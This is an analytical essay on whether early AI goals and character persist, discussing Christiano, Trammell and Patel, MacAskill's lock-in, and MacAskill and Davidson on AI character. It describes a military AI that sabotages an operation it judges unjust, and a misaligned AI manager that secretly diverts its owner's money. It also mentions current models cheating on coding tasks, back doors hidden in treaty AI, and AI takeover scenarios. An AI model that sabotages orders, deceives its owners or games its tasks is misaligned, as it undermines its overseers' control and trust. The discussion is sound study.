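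The essay also asks why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control. With truthful and highly capable AI advisers, they would know what was coming, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. But leaders might prefer advisers that flattered them, and ordinary people might be unable to act on an honest warning. An AI could correctly tell a citizen that the government needed complete reform but be unable to help because its developer had forbidden it to help destabilise governments. In the online discussion *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one participant said that nobody knows what to do even if technical alignment fully succeeds.

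The essay also tries to make the strongest case for the opposite view. In its scenario, about twenty companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for particular customers. People prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies stop offering blunter ones. As people hand over more decisions, they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that devote more than 99% of the resources they control to their own purposes. The essay's author found this case more convincing than expected but still thought such large cultural changes unlikely, partly because radical change often comes when an older generation dies, and people in this future might live much longer.

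Another objection is that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. Developers could assign millions of AI systems to alignment research, and those systems might think more than a hundred times as fast as people. If the research succeeded, later developers could correct most of the mistakes in the first systems' goals, so early goals would still wash out, but in a way most people would welcome.

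*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. People who saw their influence shrinking might organise, strike or force governments to restrict AI. Merely expecting to lose influence could be enough to start a conflict, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can start a run on it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments. If serious conflict broke out, it might preserve human control or give control to whichever side won. Either way, it would be harder to predict what difference the first systems' goals would make.

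### How quickly a change fades

How fast early goals wash out depends on the retention rate. Suppose developers make the first AGIs slightly more honest than they would otherwise have been. If each generation keeps a fraction *r* of the difference, the fraction left after *n* generations is

**rⁿ**

and the half-life, the number of generations it takes for half the difference to disappear, is log(½) ÷ log(*r*).

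| Retention rate | Left after 10 generations | Left after 50 generations | Half-life in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | almost nothing | 1 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% | about 7 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | about 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | about 693 |

If each generation keeps 90% of a change to early AI goals, only about 0.5% of it remains after 50 generations. Cutting the loss per generation from 10% to 1% makes the half-life about ten times as long. People who expect a gradual transition can therefore disagree about whether early goals will last. Christiano, for instance, expected a gradual transition and concluded that early values could persist through it.

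The half-life in years also depends on how often developers replace their systems. With two generations a year, a change with a retention rate of 0.99 would take about 35 years to lose half its size. If AI systems designed a new generation every fortnight, it would take less than three years.

The effects of a change on all later generations also add up to a limited total. At a retention rate of 0.9, the total equals ten generations of the full change, and at 0.99 it equals a hundred. In a future of a thousand equally important generations, *p* would be about 1% in the first case and 10% in the second.

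Random changes alone would not make the average effect of an early choice fade. Suppose each generation is equally likely to be slightly more or slightly less honest than the last, and nothing pulls it back towards a usual level. If the first generation starts one point higher on a scale of honesty, every later generation will also be one point higher on average. This average difference would remain even after so many random changes that nobody could detect the early choice's effect by looking at a single system.

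For the difference to disappear, something has to pull later systems towards a level that does not depend on where the first one started. This might be the behaviour that they pick up from human writing, or whatever most customers will pay for. If *x(t)* is the level of honesty in generation *t*, and *m* is the level to which it tends to revert, a simple model is

**x(t+1) = r·x(t) + (1 − r)·m**

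After *t* generations, this gives

**x(t) = m + rᵗ·(x(0) − m)**

The parent who wanted daily music at the new school would face the same problem. Suppose the first head teacher schedules music five days a week, but teacher-training colleges recommend only one. Each new head gives 90% weight to the previous head's practice and 10% to the colleges' advice. The second head schedules 4.6 days on average. After seven changes of head, the average is 2.9 days, and after fifty it is barely above one. Persuading the first head makes a difference for several decades, but the school eventually does what the colleges recommend.

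If the parent had persuaded the colleges to recommend three days, the school would have ended up close to three whatever the first head did. In the model, this is a change to *m*. Raising *m* has no effect on the first generation, but after *n* generations it has raised *x* by a fraction 1 − *rⁿ* of the increase. After one half-life, the effect is larger than that of an equal change to the first system. If the retention rate is 0.9, even a change to *m* that is a tenth as large has the larger effect after about 23 generations. A lower retention rate makes the first system's goals less important and also makes a change to *m* take effect sooner.

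An early AI system might change *m* without passing its goals directly to any successor. Kulveit and colleagues describe how, in early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved like an emotional and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online and newspapers reported on them, so Sydney became part of the text used to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then get other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to behave similarly. This happened by accident, and companies now usually modify their products to prevent it, but it suggests that an early system can affect what later systems learn even when a different company builds them.

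Laws, technical standards and customers' expectations could have a similar effect. The founders of the United States could not make later politicians share all their opinions, but they created a constitution that every later politician had to work with. The effect of an early choice that changes *m* lasts as long as *m* stays changed, which could be centuries for a constitution and a few years for a fashion in chatbots.

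It would not last if competition determined *m*. In Garfinkel's account of farming, a band could choose to keep hunting, but it could not change the fact that farming supported more people on the same land. If the most profitable AI systems always replaced the others, developers could choose the goals of the first generation and still have no lasting effect on the goals of later generations.

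## The case that early values persist through gradual replacement

Early goals fade if each AI generation loses part of what the previous one valued. *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) gives a reason to think these losses could become very small even if power stays divided among many owners. It begins by observing that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on today's world. Christiano thought AI might change this, so that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI arrives could matter for a very long time. He presented this as a likely outcome without endorsing it.

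### A model in which shares stay fixed

In Christiano's model, people use this year's resources to produce next year's, and whoever controls the resources also controls the output. He preferred to think of values, rather than people, as having control, because one person can have conflicting values. For example, a woman who leaves half her savings to her grandchildren and half to a donkey sanctuary divides control of the money between love of her family and concern for donkeys.

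If everyone reinvested everything, the world would grow richer but its resources would stay divided in the same proportions. If agents with certain values controlled 1% of all resources at the start, agents with those values would go on controlling about 1% indefinitely.

Many people want to spend some of their money now. Suppose two investors each earn 10% a year. One wants to protect forests in the distant future and reinvests the full return. The other wants a comfortable life and spends half her return, so her fortune grows by only 5% a year.

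| Year | Patient investor | Impatient investor | Patient investor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1 million | £99 million | 1% |
| 50 | £117 million | £1.1 billion | 9% |
| 100 | £13.8 billion | £13.0 billion | 51% |
| 200 | £190 trillion | £1.7 trillion | 99% |

Both investors become enormously rich, but the impatient one ends up with almost no influence over how the world uses its resources. Christiano expected people or machines with very patient values to gain nearly all of this influence in such a world. Their shares would then stay fixed as long as they remained patient.

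In the leverage formula, values that control 1% of resources have a small *s*, but their *p* could be close to one even without a singleton to protect them.

### Why people break the model and machines might not

Christiano called the model naïve and did not think it described the present world. One reason is that children do not reliably share their parents' values. Human nature and chance events also shape children's values, and adults change their minds as they age. Christiano therefore thought that society approaches a state that hardly depends on what any one generation decided. But he thought owners or earlier machines could probably set the values of new machines directly. If 1% of machines held certain values and owned 1% of the world's resources, they could make sure that 1% of new machines held those values too.

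Investors also lose influence today because most income goes to workers. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital and collects no share of wages receives only about 0.3% of what the world produces. If machines did all the work, she would own about 1% of the machines and receive what they earned.

Trammell and Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) why automation would make such a difference. Hammers become less valuable when there are not enough hands to use them, so investors who accumulate capital push down its returns and push up wages. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. But robots that needed no human help would stay useful as they multiplied, and capital's share would rise towards 100%. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also expects this, and concludes that the distribution of capital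 alone would then determine the distribution of pre-tax income.

Governments also redistribute wealth through taxes. Christiano thought machines might win political representation in at least some states, because they could argue as persuasively as people and seem as sympathetic. If 1% of the machines held certain values and had the same political rights as the rest, he saw no particular reason to expect redistribution to reduce those values' share.

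Finally, owners die, and it is hard to find a manager who wants exactly what the owner wanted. A machine could be designed to share its predecessor's values exactly. Once technology stopped changing much, the same machine, or copies of it, could stay in charge forever without becoming obsolete.

Christiano traced all these difficulties to two facts: people are the world's most important resource, and nobody can control future people. He thought this was a quirk of biology, because evolution produced human beings and we barely understand how we work. By contrast, he expected people to understand and control the technologies they developed. That expectation looks less reliable now than in 2014. Developers train AI systems on huge amounts of data instead of designing each part, and they cannot simply look inside a system to find out what it values.

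He considered his conclusion plausible but far from certain. He also warned that the transition itself could shift a great deal of influence from people to machines with alien values, which might then keep it.

### Leaks

Christiano argued that investors can keep their share of the world's resources even though they rarely capture everything their investments produce. If storms destroy 1% of all property every year, the whole economy grows more slowly, but everyone's share stays the same. If other people pick up what owners lose, then looking for such windfalls is a profitable activity that investors can own part of. Someone with 5% of the world's resources would also own 5% of the machines that collect these windfalls.

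*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) disputes that owners could keep up this way. A feudal landlord knew roughly how much grain a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly all the surplus. He was much less able to predict what a factory on the same field would earn, so the factory's owner could keep what it earned beyond the rent. Investors might find new AI businesses just as hard to understand. Nor can they buy a small piece of everything, since even today no fund owns a share of every start-up.

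If existing owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, their share shrinks just as a goal does when its retention rate is 0.99, halving in about 69 rounds. According to the essay, owners today probably capture less than half of new value. If they kept half their share each round, they would have about 3% of their original share after five rounds. They might still become far richer even as their share fell.

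Christiano's argument works if existing investors own the AI systems that start new companies, at least for investors who hold a piece of all of them. But if the AI systems can keep the profits themselves, their values gain whatever share the investors lose.

### Property and taxes

The model also assumes that property rights will last. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz lists this among their unstated assumptions. Others are that people will remain the main holders of capital and will keep control of their decisions when AI systems can outthink them. Mowshowitz thinks it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive superintelligence, particularly if some people's claims extend to whole galaxies.

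Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives a reason why respect for people's property might survive. Alaska's wealth, leaving out federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and take it, and Alaska could not stop them by force. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that people elsewhere would worry about losing their own property next, and would stop working and investing. Similarly, AI systems with property of their own might leave people's property alone because they would not want other AI systems to start taking theirs.

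This argument applies only if there are many AI systems and none can take everything alone, so it suits gradual replacement much better than a fast takeover by a single AI. Assadi worries most about a powerful AI society suddenly encountering ours, as Europeans encountered the Tasmanians around 1800. He thinks people would be safer if AI systems gradually joined human companies and legal systems, just as a man who sells ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon.

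Mowshowitz replies that AI systems could agree to take people's property while respecting one another's. He says powerful groups have often done this to people who were rich but had lost their power. Assadi doubts that all AI systems could easily act together, because they might hide information or be unable to guarantee their promises. Alliances between some people and some AI systems might make as much sense as an alliance of all AIs against all people.

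Even if property survived, taxes could gradually remove the effect of early ownership. A steep tax on large fortunes would pull every fortune towards the average. Trammell and Patel think AI strengthens the case for such taxes, because governments would no longer need to let people keep their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to think income from inherited capital is less deserved than wages. Trammell and Ho (2026) add in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people without savings might have no way to support themselves, and so would have a strong reason to demand redistribution.

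But owners could avoid a national tax by investing elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she puts all her new investment in the second country, it will hold twice as much of her capital as the first after around a decade if returns are 5% a year, or within a year if returns are 100%. Rapid growth might therefore make taxes harder to enforce unless many countries adopted them together.

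### When some fortunes grow faster

Shares also stay fixed only if everyone's resources grow at the same rate. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes one argument that growth rates would be equal. If AI systems do all the work, including starting businesses, and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, everyone earns the same return.

Trammell and Patel expect returns to remain unequal because some of the best investments are open only to large investors. Private firms, whose shares ordinary people usually cannot buy, have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%. If this pattern continues, wealth will concentrate among people who start out very rich, save almost everything, take the right amount of risk and commit themselves and their heirs to doing the same.

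Small differences in growth rates eventually have large effects. If one investor's fortune grows by 10% a year and everyone else's by 9%, a 1% share becomes half of everything in about 500 years. But equally patient investors can have different goals. Someone saving to build telescopes and someone saving to build cathedrals could both reinvest everything, and their fortunes would grow at the same rate. Their early difference in values would last unless competition also favoured one of those goals.

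### How values could last without a world ruler

MacAskill's Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes several other ways for values to survive. He compares history to a roulette ball, which bounces around unpredictably but eventually settles in one slot, so he doesn't think past upheavals show that the future will be equally changeable.

Early values could persist if each generation designs the next to share them. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers can choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to do the same for their children. A society could then keep its values without secret police, because each new generation would sincerely agree with them. This might also end moral progress by accident. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them.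 If morality advances in the same way, people who design their successors to agree with them could preserve their own moral mistakes.

People might also alter their own minds to make their beliefs permanent. A religious believer could ensure that no evidence would ever change her mind about her faith. MacAskill thought social pressure might lead many others to do something similar, perhaps by giving themselves an unshakeable horror of opinions their neighbours condemned. He expected this to be easiest for digital people, whose minds would be software, but thought biological people might eventually manage it too.

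These technologies could prevent value drift within a society, but a rival might still conquer it. Countries could reduce that danger by signing treaties that AI systems enforce. Each side would program its military and police AI to uphold the treaty and would let the other side verify this. MacAskill thought this would be possible in principle if researchers came to understand the inner workings of AI systems much better. Assadi points out that one side could hide a back door in a system that both helped build, and that the weaker side might lack the skill to find it.

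Values might also face less disruption if technology stopped advancing. MacAskill uses "technological maturity" to mean the point at which society has discovered essentially everything it can. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. After technological maturity, attackers would make no such discoveries, so if defence were easier than attack at that point, the balance of power could last indefinitely.

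This advantage, which scholars of international relations call defence-dominance, might be especially strong in space. If star systems are very hard to capture, whoever settles one first could hold it for as long as they liked. A "finders keepers" rule would favour the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Later sales and gifts could change who owned what, but the starting allocation would still matter a great deal. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, because the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

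If defence is easier than attack, agents with early values who control 1% of the stars could keep them even if they competed poorly. In Christiano's model, they would have to reinvest as successfully as everyone else to keep their share. Garfinkel's hunters had neither advantage, because their neighbours could both outgrow them and take their land.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Leaders would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only 10 years. They use that time to make sure they can hold it for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". His example is a world government, but a single country could do the same if its rivals could not attack it.

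Escape velocity requires the risk of losing power to shrink quickly enough from one period to the next that all the later risks add up to a finite total. Making each period longer than the last isn't enough. Suppose the periods last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, and the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each. After seven periods, or 1,270 years, their chance of still being in charge is a little under half, and it keeps falling towards zero. If they instead halve the risk each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of holding power for ever is about 81%.

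Early agreement on a few minimal moral rules might also lead to a much more complete lock-in later. MacAskill gives the example of the American founders' liberal values. If the United States developed superintelligence first and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders could have steered the distant future in a direction they would have liked, even though they knew nothing about AI.

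MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, and he expects most of that reduction to come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. A reduction of that size would still leave plenty undecided. If the future were going to be either wonderful or worthless, with equal chances of each, learning enough to put the chance of one outcome at about 79% would reduce the variance by a third. The estimate is his own judgement, not the result of a calculation, and someone who finds these mechanisms less likely could reasonably choose a much smaller figure.

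### Karnofsky's doubts

Holden Karnofsky wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI might make some societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls the claim about stability one of the weakest parts of the series. He had discussed it in a "hand-wavy" way and had no detailed technical report to support it. *AGI and Lock-in* later filled some of that gap.

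Like Finnveden and his co-authors, Karnofsky thought technology could remove many of the usual causes of change within a society. It might also make floods and shortages rare. With less to improve, governments would have less reason to change things. He was much less sure that technology would stop societies from attacking or threatening one another. If it didn't, even a government with complete control at home might have to keep changing to survive.

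He gave three reasons why military competition might end anyway. The first developer of advanced AI might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress and take control of Earth. The great powers might divide up the galaxy and agree to leave one another alone. Space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack. A gradual transition without a singleton would have to rely on an agreement or a defensive advantage, and nobody knows whether either would last.

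If competition continued, the future might still be predictable. Karnofsky imagined a galaxy full of ambitious, aggressive digital beings that worked almost all the time, because societies of such beings had beaten the others. In that future, the goals of the first AI systems would matter very little. He also described a third kind of future, in which people deliberately preserved freedom and diversity, and neither lock-in nor competition determined what happened.

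Karnofsky thought that a society might still end up locked in eventually, since it can choose lock-in at any time but may be unable to leave it. If an open society had a 1% chance of choosing lock-in each decade, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years. But this assumes that someone who chooses lock-in can achieve it, which is the part of the argument Karnofsky doubted most. He said he was far from confident about lock-in, and he believed most of his case for the importance of this century would hold without it.

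### Whose values would last

The values that last might belong to the owners of the first AI systems rather than to the systems. Suppose a woman owns a shipping company and wants its profits spent on protecting coral reefs. Her first AI manager is unusually frank with suppliers, which she has never cared about. Each year she replaces the manager with a better system and tells the new one to protect the reefs. After fifty replacements the company still protects reefs, but the frankness may have disappeared with the first manager, in which case the retention rate would be close to one for the owner's values and close to zero for the early AI's own disposition.

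Christiano's claim that "owners or predecessors" could set the values of new machines covers two very different futures. The owners' values persist if owners set them, but the first machines' goals persist if earlier machines set them and machines can hold property. In a later post, *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), Christiano predicted that human values would not be the only ones to shape the future.

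Owners might also fail to give their machines the values they wanted. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect human-level AI systems to be misaligned by default. If the shipping manager secretly wanted to build as many ships as possible, it might gradually spend the reef money on shipyards. Its goal would then last only if the manager could pass it to its successors, which might be as hard for the manager as it had been for the owner.

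Owners could lose influence even without misalignment. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that managers usually know much more about a company than its investors do and have more reason to pay attention to it. Investors with small stakes in thousands of companies have little reason to look closely at any of them. These investors could still legally own nearly everything long after AI managers had begun making all the important decisions.

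The lasting values might also be those of an AI company. One participant in the online discussion *On Owning Galaxies* expected successful developers to keep training AI to follow a public document, much as they do now. The document would require the AI to serve its users, obey the law and accept changes from a company board. Money and property might then survive because nobody had taken the time to replace them. An early choice about the document's wording could also last if later companies copied it, whatever any individual owner or AI system wanted. Another participant doubted that training had made current systems care about such documents, since some still cheated on programming tasks.

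People who try to shape the goals of the first AI systems therefore cannot assume that their work will last just because some values do. If owners stay in control, an AI system's own goals may have a lasting effect only by changing what owners want or who becomes an owner. A system that persuaded the shipping owner to care about reefs could affect the oceans for centuries, even if she replaced it the following week.

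## The case that early AI character matters through its effect on the transition

An AI manager that changes its owner's mind can have a lasting effect even if no later system shares its goals. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) make a much broader version of this argument in *The importance of AI character*. They expect AI systems to advise leaders, draft laws and run whole organisations, perhaps including armies, before anyone builds superintelligence. How those systems behave could affect who holds power and which rules are in force when superintelligence arrives.

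An AI system's character here means its stable dispositions to behave in certain ways when it faces a choice, an ambiguous situation or conflicting considerations. A company can change this character without retraining the model, for instance by rewriting its standing instructions or adding a filter that blocks some answers. A system that rigidly follows a list of rules also has a character. Some companies publish descriptions of the character they want, such as Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec.

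When the same text appeared on the online forum LessWrong as *AI character is a big deal*, J Bostock complained that the definition of "character" was so broad that the word could just as well be "values" or "goals". One of the two authors replied that "goals" suggests a system that acts to bring about particular outcomes, and they did not want to assume that all AI systems would work that way.

### The general's order

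In one of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios, a general planning a coup is in charge of building a new army regiment. He tells the AI managing the project to make the regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. If this AI obeys the law itself but follows any instruction its rules don't forbid, it will build the regiment unless a rule forbids it to create other AI systems that break the law. An AI with a different character would recognise the plan, refuse and report him.

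MacAskill and Davidson end the scenario there, but its effects could last. A coup usually needs the cooperation of many people. During the attempted Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters ordered an elite unit called Alpha Group to attack the Russian White House, where Boris Yeltsin and his democratic allies had taken refuge. Its commanders refused, and the coup failed. Machines built to obey the general would not refuse. If he took power, he could make the country's next AI systems loyal to him too, and use each period of rule to secure a longer one, as in MacAskill's account of lock-in escape velocity. Fifty years later, the regime could still exist because of what the AI that managed the project did in its first few weeks, even if nobody remembered that AI and its successors had quite different dispositions.

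Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone gives an order like this during the transition, that a rule against building lawbreaking AI would cut the coup's chance of success from 40% to 10%, and that one successful coup in five would lead to a permanent dictatorship. The rule would then reduce the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.3 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the calculation does not include a retention rate, because the AI only needs to have the right disposition when the general gives his order.

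The general might get around the rule by using another company's AI, retraining a model to remove it, or dividing the work into tasks that look harmless separately. For example, one system might buy the vehicles while another writes software that checks who is giving a command. The rule would therefore help most if every sufficiently capable system had it and could recognise what the separate tasks were for.

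An AI that is too ready to disobey could also cause trouble. In another scenario, the armed forces use an honest system that cares about the greater good. It reasonably concludes that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the system's developer of building a dangerous, ideological weapon, and the armed forces switch to a rival's system that just follows instructions. The first system's character has reduced its own *s* in the leverage formula.

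### Advice and persuasion

Character could also matter through the advice AI systems give. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly refused to use military force as the Soviet Union disintegrated, despite intense pressure from hardliners. MacAskill and Davidson ask what might have happened if AI systems had been the closest advisers of leaders like him. They imagine a head of state who wants to seize part of an allied country and asks her AI chief of staff for a plan. A flattering system would praise her courage and start work, while a more candid one would tell her the idea has serious problems and try to make her think them through.

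Small effects could also add up over many ordinary conversations. If 200 million people asked an AI how to vote, and a difference in its manner changed one vote in a thousand, 200,000 votes would change. AI systems could affect how willing people are to reconsider their beliefs. For example, a church might encourage its members to use an AI that helps them keep their faith. The AI could help them live by the church's teachings while still telling them about other views, or it could help them cut off friends who disagree.

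### How much room competition leaves

MacAskill and Davidson think the main objection to their argument is that companies and users will leave little room for AIs to differ in character. Competition for customers, public approval and military power may push every company towards AI that is as helpful as possible, flatters people and never refuses a military order. Or companies may let customers choose their AI's character. Human instructions would then limit how much any character affects the result. An AI that adds up a company's accounts should get the same total whatever its character, and someone determined to seize power can ignore an AI's objections or trick it into helping.

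For example, an AI company has to decide how to divide its computing power between alignment research and making its systems more capable. An AI adviser might argue for more alignment research, but the company's leaders would decide, and market pressure would probably influence them far more than the adviser would. This could remain true even if AI systems did all the other work and the leaders saw only a tiny fraction of it. Chief executives of large companies already direct thousands of people whose work they never see.

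MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures considerably reduce the influence of work on AI character, but don't think the pressures determine character completely. Companies with very different cultures can succeed in the same industry, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already behave differently. There may be only a handful of leading developers, or just one at the most important time. Human instructions also leave many things open. Someone who asks an AI how to decide between two candidates may have only a vague idea of what help she wants, and would be happy with many different answers.

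They add that a very fast transition might not give the market enough time to remove characters that are only slightly less profitable. If a company's choice of character makes it shrink by 5% a year relative to its rivals, it will keep about 90% of its relative size after two years. But competition might speed up too. If companies released new models every week and the company lost 5% with each release, it would keep less than 1% after two years. Only market evidence can show how large such losses are.

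Some changes to an AI's character might cost a company almost nothing. Few customers choose an AI for how it would behave in a constitutional crisis, so a developer could prepare it for one without losing business. Users might be mildly annoyed when an AI encourages them to think about their values, but not enough to switch to another. Developers get few chances to see whether their preparations for rare situations work. MacAskill and Davidson suggest testing systems in thousands of simulated crises, though a simulation may leave out whatever makes the real crisis hard.

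### What the public comes to expect

Early AI systems could also change what later customers want, and companies would then build whatever people had come to expect. MacAskill and Davidson contrast "obedient" AI, which follows instructions except in rare cases, with "ethical" AI, which also tries to steer towards what is good for society or for the user in the long term. Most people do not yet have firm expectations about which kind they will get. People whose first assistants have ethical commitments may be horrified when a later one helps with something unethical, while people whose first assistants do anything legal, however questionable, may come to think of AI as a tool and resent one that refuses.

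Suppose five companies of equal size sell AI assistants. Users come to expect whatever most assistants do, and companies then build what users expect. If three of the assistants initially refuse to help with a legal but nasty smear campaign and two agree, users come to expect refusal, and the other two companies change their assistants to match. If one of the three had agreed instead, all five would have ended up helping with smear campaigns. Once all five match, no company would gain by changing alone, because its users would dislike the surprise.

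This situation is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing alone. The example has two equilibria, and early choices determine which one the market reaches. The market could stay there through any number of new models, even if developers trained each one from scratch, because the first systems would have set *m*, the level to which later systems revert.

However, there might be only one equilibrium. If nearly everyone prefers an obedient assistant when they really want something done, companies will eventually build obedient assistants, whatever people used first. An equilibrium might also not last. MacAskill and Davidson mention that public attitudes toward nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition have changed greatly. These cases suggest that early systems could influence public opinion, but that later events could change it again.

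Laws could make an early choice about AI character harder to reverse, because public expectations may influence how governments regulate AI, and regulations often outlast the opinions behind them. Early choices could also last because companies reuse old training data, employees resist changing their methods, or one generation of AI helps develop the next.

People could know that an early choice would last and still not know which choice is better. In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *AI character is a big deal* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026), Michael Townsend pointed out that ethical AI might make misalignment more dangerous, while obedient AI might make misuse easier. If someone is only 60% confident that ethical AI is better, and being wrong would do as much harm as being right would do good, the expected benefit of promoting it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or a fifth of what it would be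 if they were certain. Davidson replied that the trade-off is real, which makes it hugely valuable to study it and look for ways to get the main benefits of both. Another commenter suggested that many specific cases would have clearer answers than the general question, just as courts can often settle a particular dispute without a complete theory of justice.

### Agreeing on behaviour in advance

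Governments will probably care a great deal about AI character once AI is powerful enough to threaten them. The United States government would not want AI that might try to overthrow it, and China's leaders would not want foreign armies to have AI that would help overthrow the Communist Party. MacAskill and Davidson expect that, by default, governments will make their demands about AI character hastily. A government might seize an AI company, or threaten the country whose AI was most advanced.

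In one of their scenarios, country A is six months ahead of country B in AI development, and B's leaders fear that A's AI will help depose them. If they don't know how it would respond to an order to do so, they may threaten to attack A's data centres. B has less reason to attack if the two countries have negotiated a joint constitution for their AI systems and each can verify that the other's systems follow it.

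MacAskill and Davidson call this "compromise alignment". It means finding behaviour that a broad coalition of powerful groups could accept and getting their agreement before a crisis. It differs from aligning AI with one person's or group's intentions, or with one theory of ethics. For example, the agreement might settle the question of the unjust operation in advance by stating when a military AI would help and when it would refuse. Such an agreement would give developers less freedom to choose an AI's character, but everyone could predict its behaviour more easily. Hidden back doors would be as much of a problem here as in treaties that AI systems enforce.

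### Before superintelligence

MacAskill and Davidson expect today's work on AI character to have most of its effect before superintelligence. They think this work might also influence the character of superintelligence itself, in which case writing an AI's constitution would be "like writing instructions to god".

Robert M, another LessWrong commenter, thought this was backwards. If superintelligence is coming, he argued, almost everything that matters now matters because it affects how that transition goes. A co-author agreed and said the difference was in how early AI would affect the transition. Slightly superhuman AI systems would do much of the work on superintelligence, and their work would override most of what people decide today about its character. But early AI could still affect which countries and companies develop superintelligence, what laws they follow, and whether one autocratic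 leader controls it.

Michael Dickens was more sceptical in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion. He expected superintelligence to control the long-term future completely, so he thought the only thing that mattered before it arrived was how people built it. He also doubted that current ways of training an AI's character would work on superintelligence. Davidson replied that what happens before superintelligence would influence its values and who controls it, much as people's behaviour over the past two decades has shaped today's AI. He added that if developers later needed new training methods, they could use them to aim for the same character.

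### Leaving the choice to later people

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that people who stay in control can settle these questions later. With aligned and vastly superintelligent advisers, they would be much better able to decide what kind of future they wanted and unlikely to waste it because of accidents along the way. The participant thought such accidents would matter only if people stopped developing superintelligence forever, which seemed unlikely and would itself be a catastrophe. On this view, worrying about coups or the quality of people's moral reflection largely distracts from keeping humans in control.

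The author's reply in that exchange was about the meaning of "AI character" rather than this argument, but the point about autocratic leaders suggests an answer. If the general's coup succeeds, he and his allies will settle these questions later, and nobody else would have the authority to overrule them. Even with excellent advisers, they might not want to give up power, and they could order the advisers never to discuss it.

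The objection is more convincing for choices that people can easily reverse. If today's assistants are too cautious about medical questions, later developers can make them bolder. The objection is less convincing for choices that affect who can make decisions later, or whether those people will be willing to change their minds. Someone who wants to leave most questions to future people therefore has a reason to support AI that refuses to help with coups and warns leaders before they do anything irreversible.

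### If training a character does not work

Robert M's other main objection was that MacAskill and Davidson seemed to assume developers could reliably give AI systems the values they wanted. If developers can't, *c* may be close to zero, however much an AI's character would affect the transition. One of the two agreed that their text should have said more clearly that the work is less valuable if alignment is very hard. The work needs some predictable link between the character developers aim for and the one they get.

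The same author put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 10%, but thought even much more pessimistic people should see some value in the work. Someone who puts that chance at 80% still leaves a 20% chance that alignment succeeds, and in that case the choice of character could matter enormously. The choice might also make takeover less likely, perhaps reducing a pessimist's estimate from 95% to 90%, which would double the chance of avoiding it.

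MacAskill and Davidson give several reasons why choosing the right character might have this effect. Developers may find it easier to make an AI dislike holding power than to make it want a very specific outcome. If they aim for several independent safety traits, such as honesty and deference to humans, failing at one might not be disastrous. A misaligned AI that disliked risk might also cooperate with people. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill compared this to people in rich democracies, who rarely rebel because they have too much to lose.

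Suppose a misaligned AI has a 1% chance of seizing a million units of resources and gets nothing if it fails. If it cares only about the average result, people would have to guarantee it more than 10,000 units to make it cooperate. If it instead values resources according to their square root, a million units are worth 1,000 to it, so a 1% chance of getting them is worth 10. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 10, so any guaranteed offer above 100 units would be enough.

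Robert M doubted all three reasons, arguing that an AI trained not to seek power in one way might find the nearest way its developers had not ruled out, such as controlling a person who holds power. Some safety traits could be hard to produce and bad for business. And if developers could make an AI dislike risk when it considered a takeover, without making it timid in its ordinary work, they would already have enough control over its preferences to do something better. One of the authors replied that an AI might be cautious about the resources it controlled and still take risks to make progress in its work. The author thought deals with a misaligned AI were most promising when it could not easily take over.

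Anthropic reports some evidence that character training can work on current systems. The company trained Claude on documents that fit its constitution, on examples of good answers to difficult questions, and on a varied set of tasks in which it learned by trial and error. Each method made Claude less likely to misbehave in tests that tempted it to, even though the tests were unlike its training. Teaching the principles behind good behaviour seemed to work better when combined with examples. But Anthropic was testing its own model, and the results may not carry over to much more capable systems.

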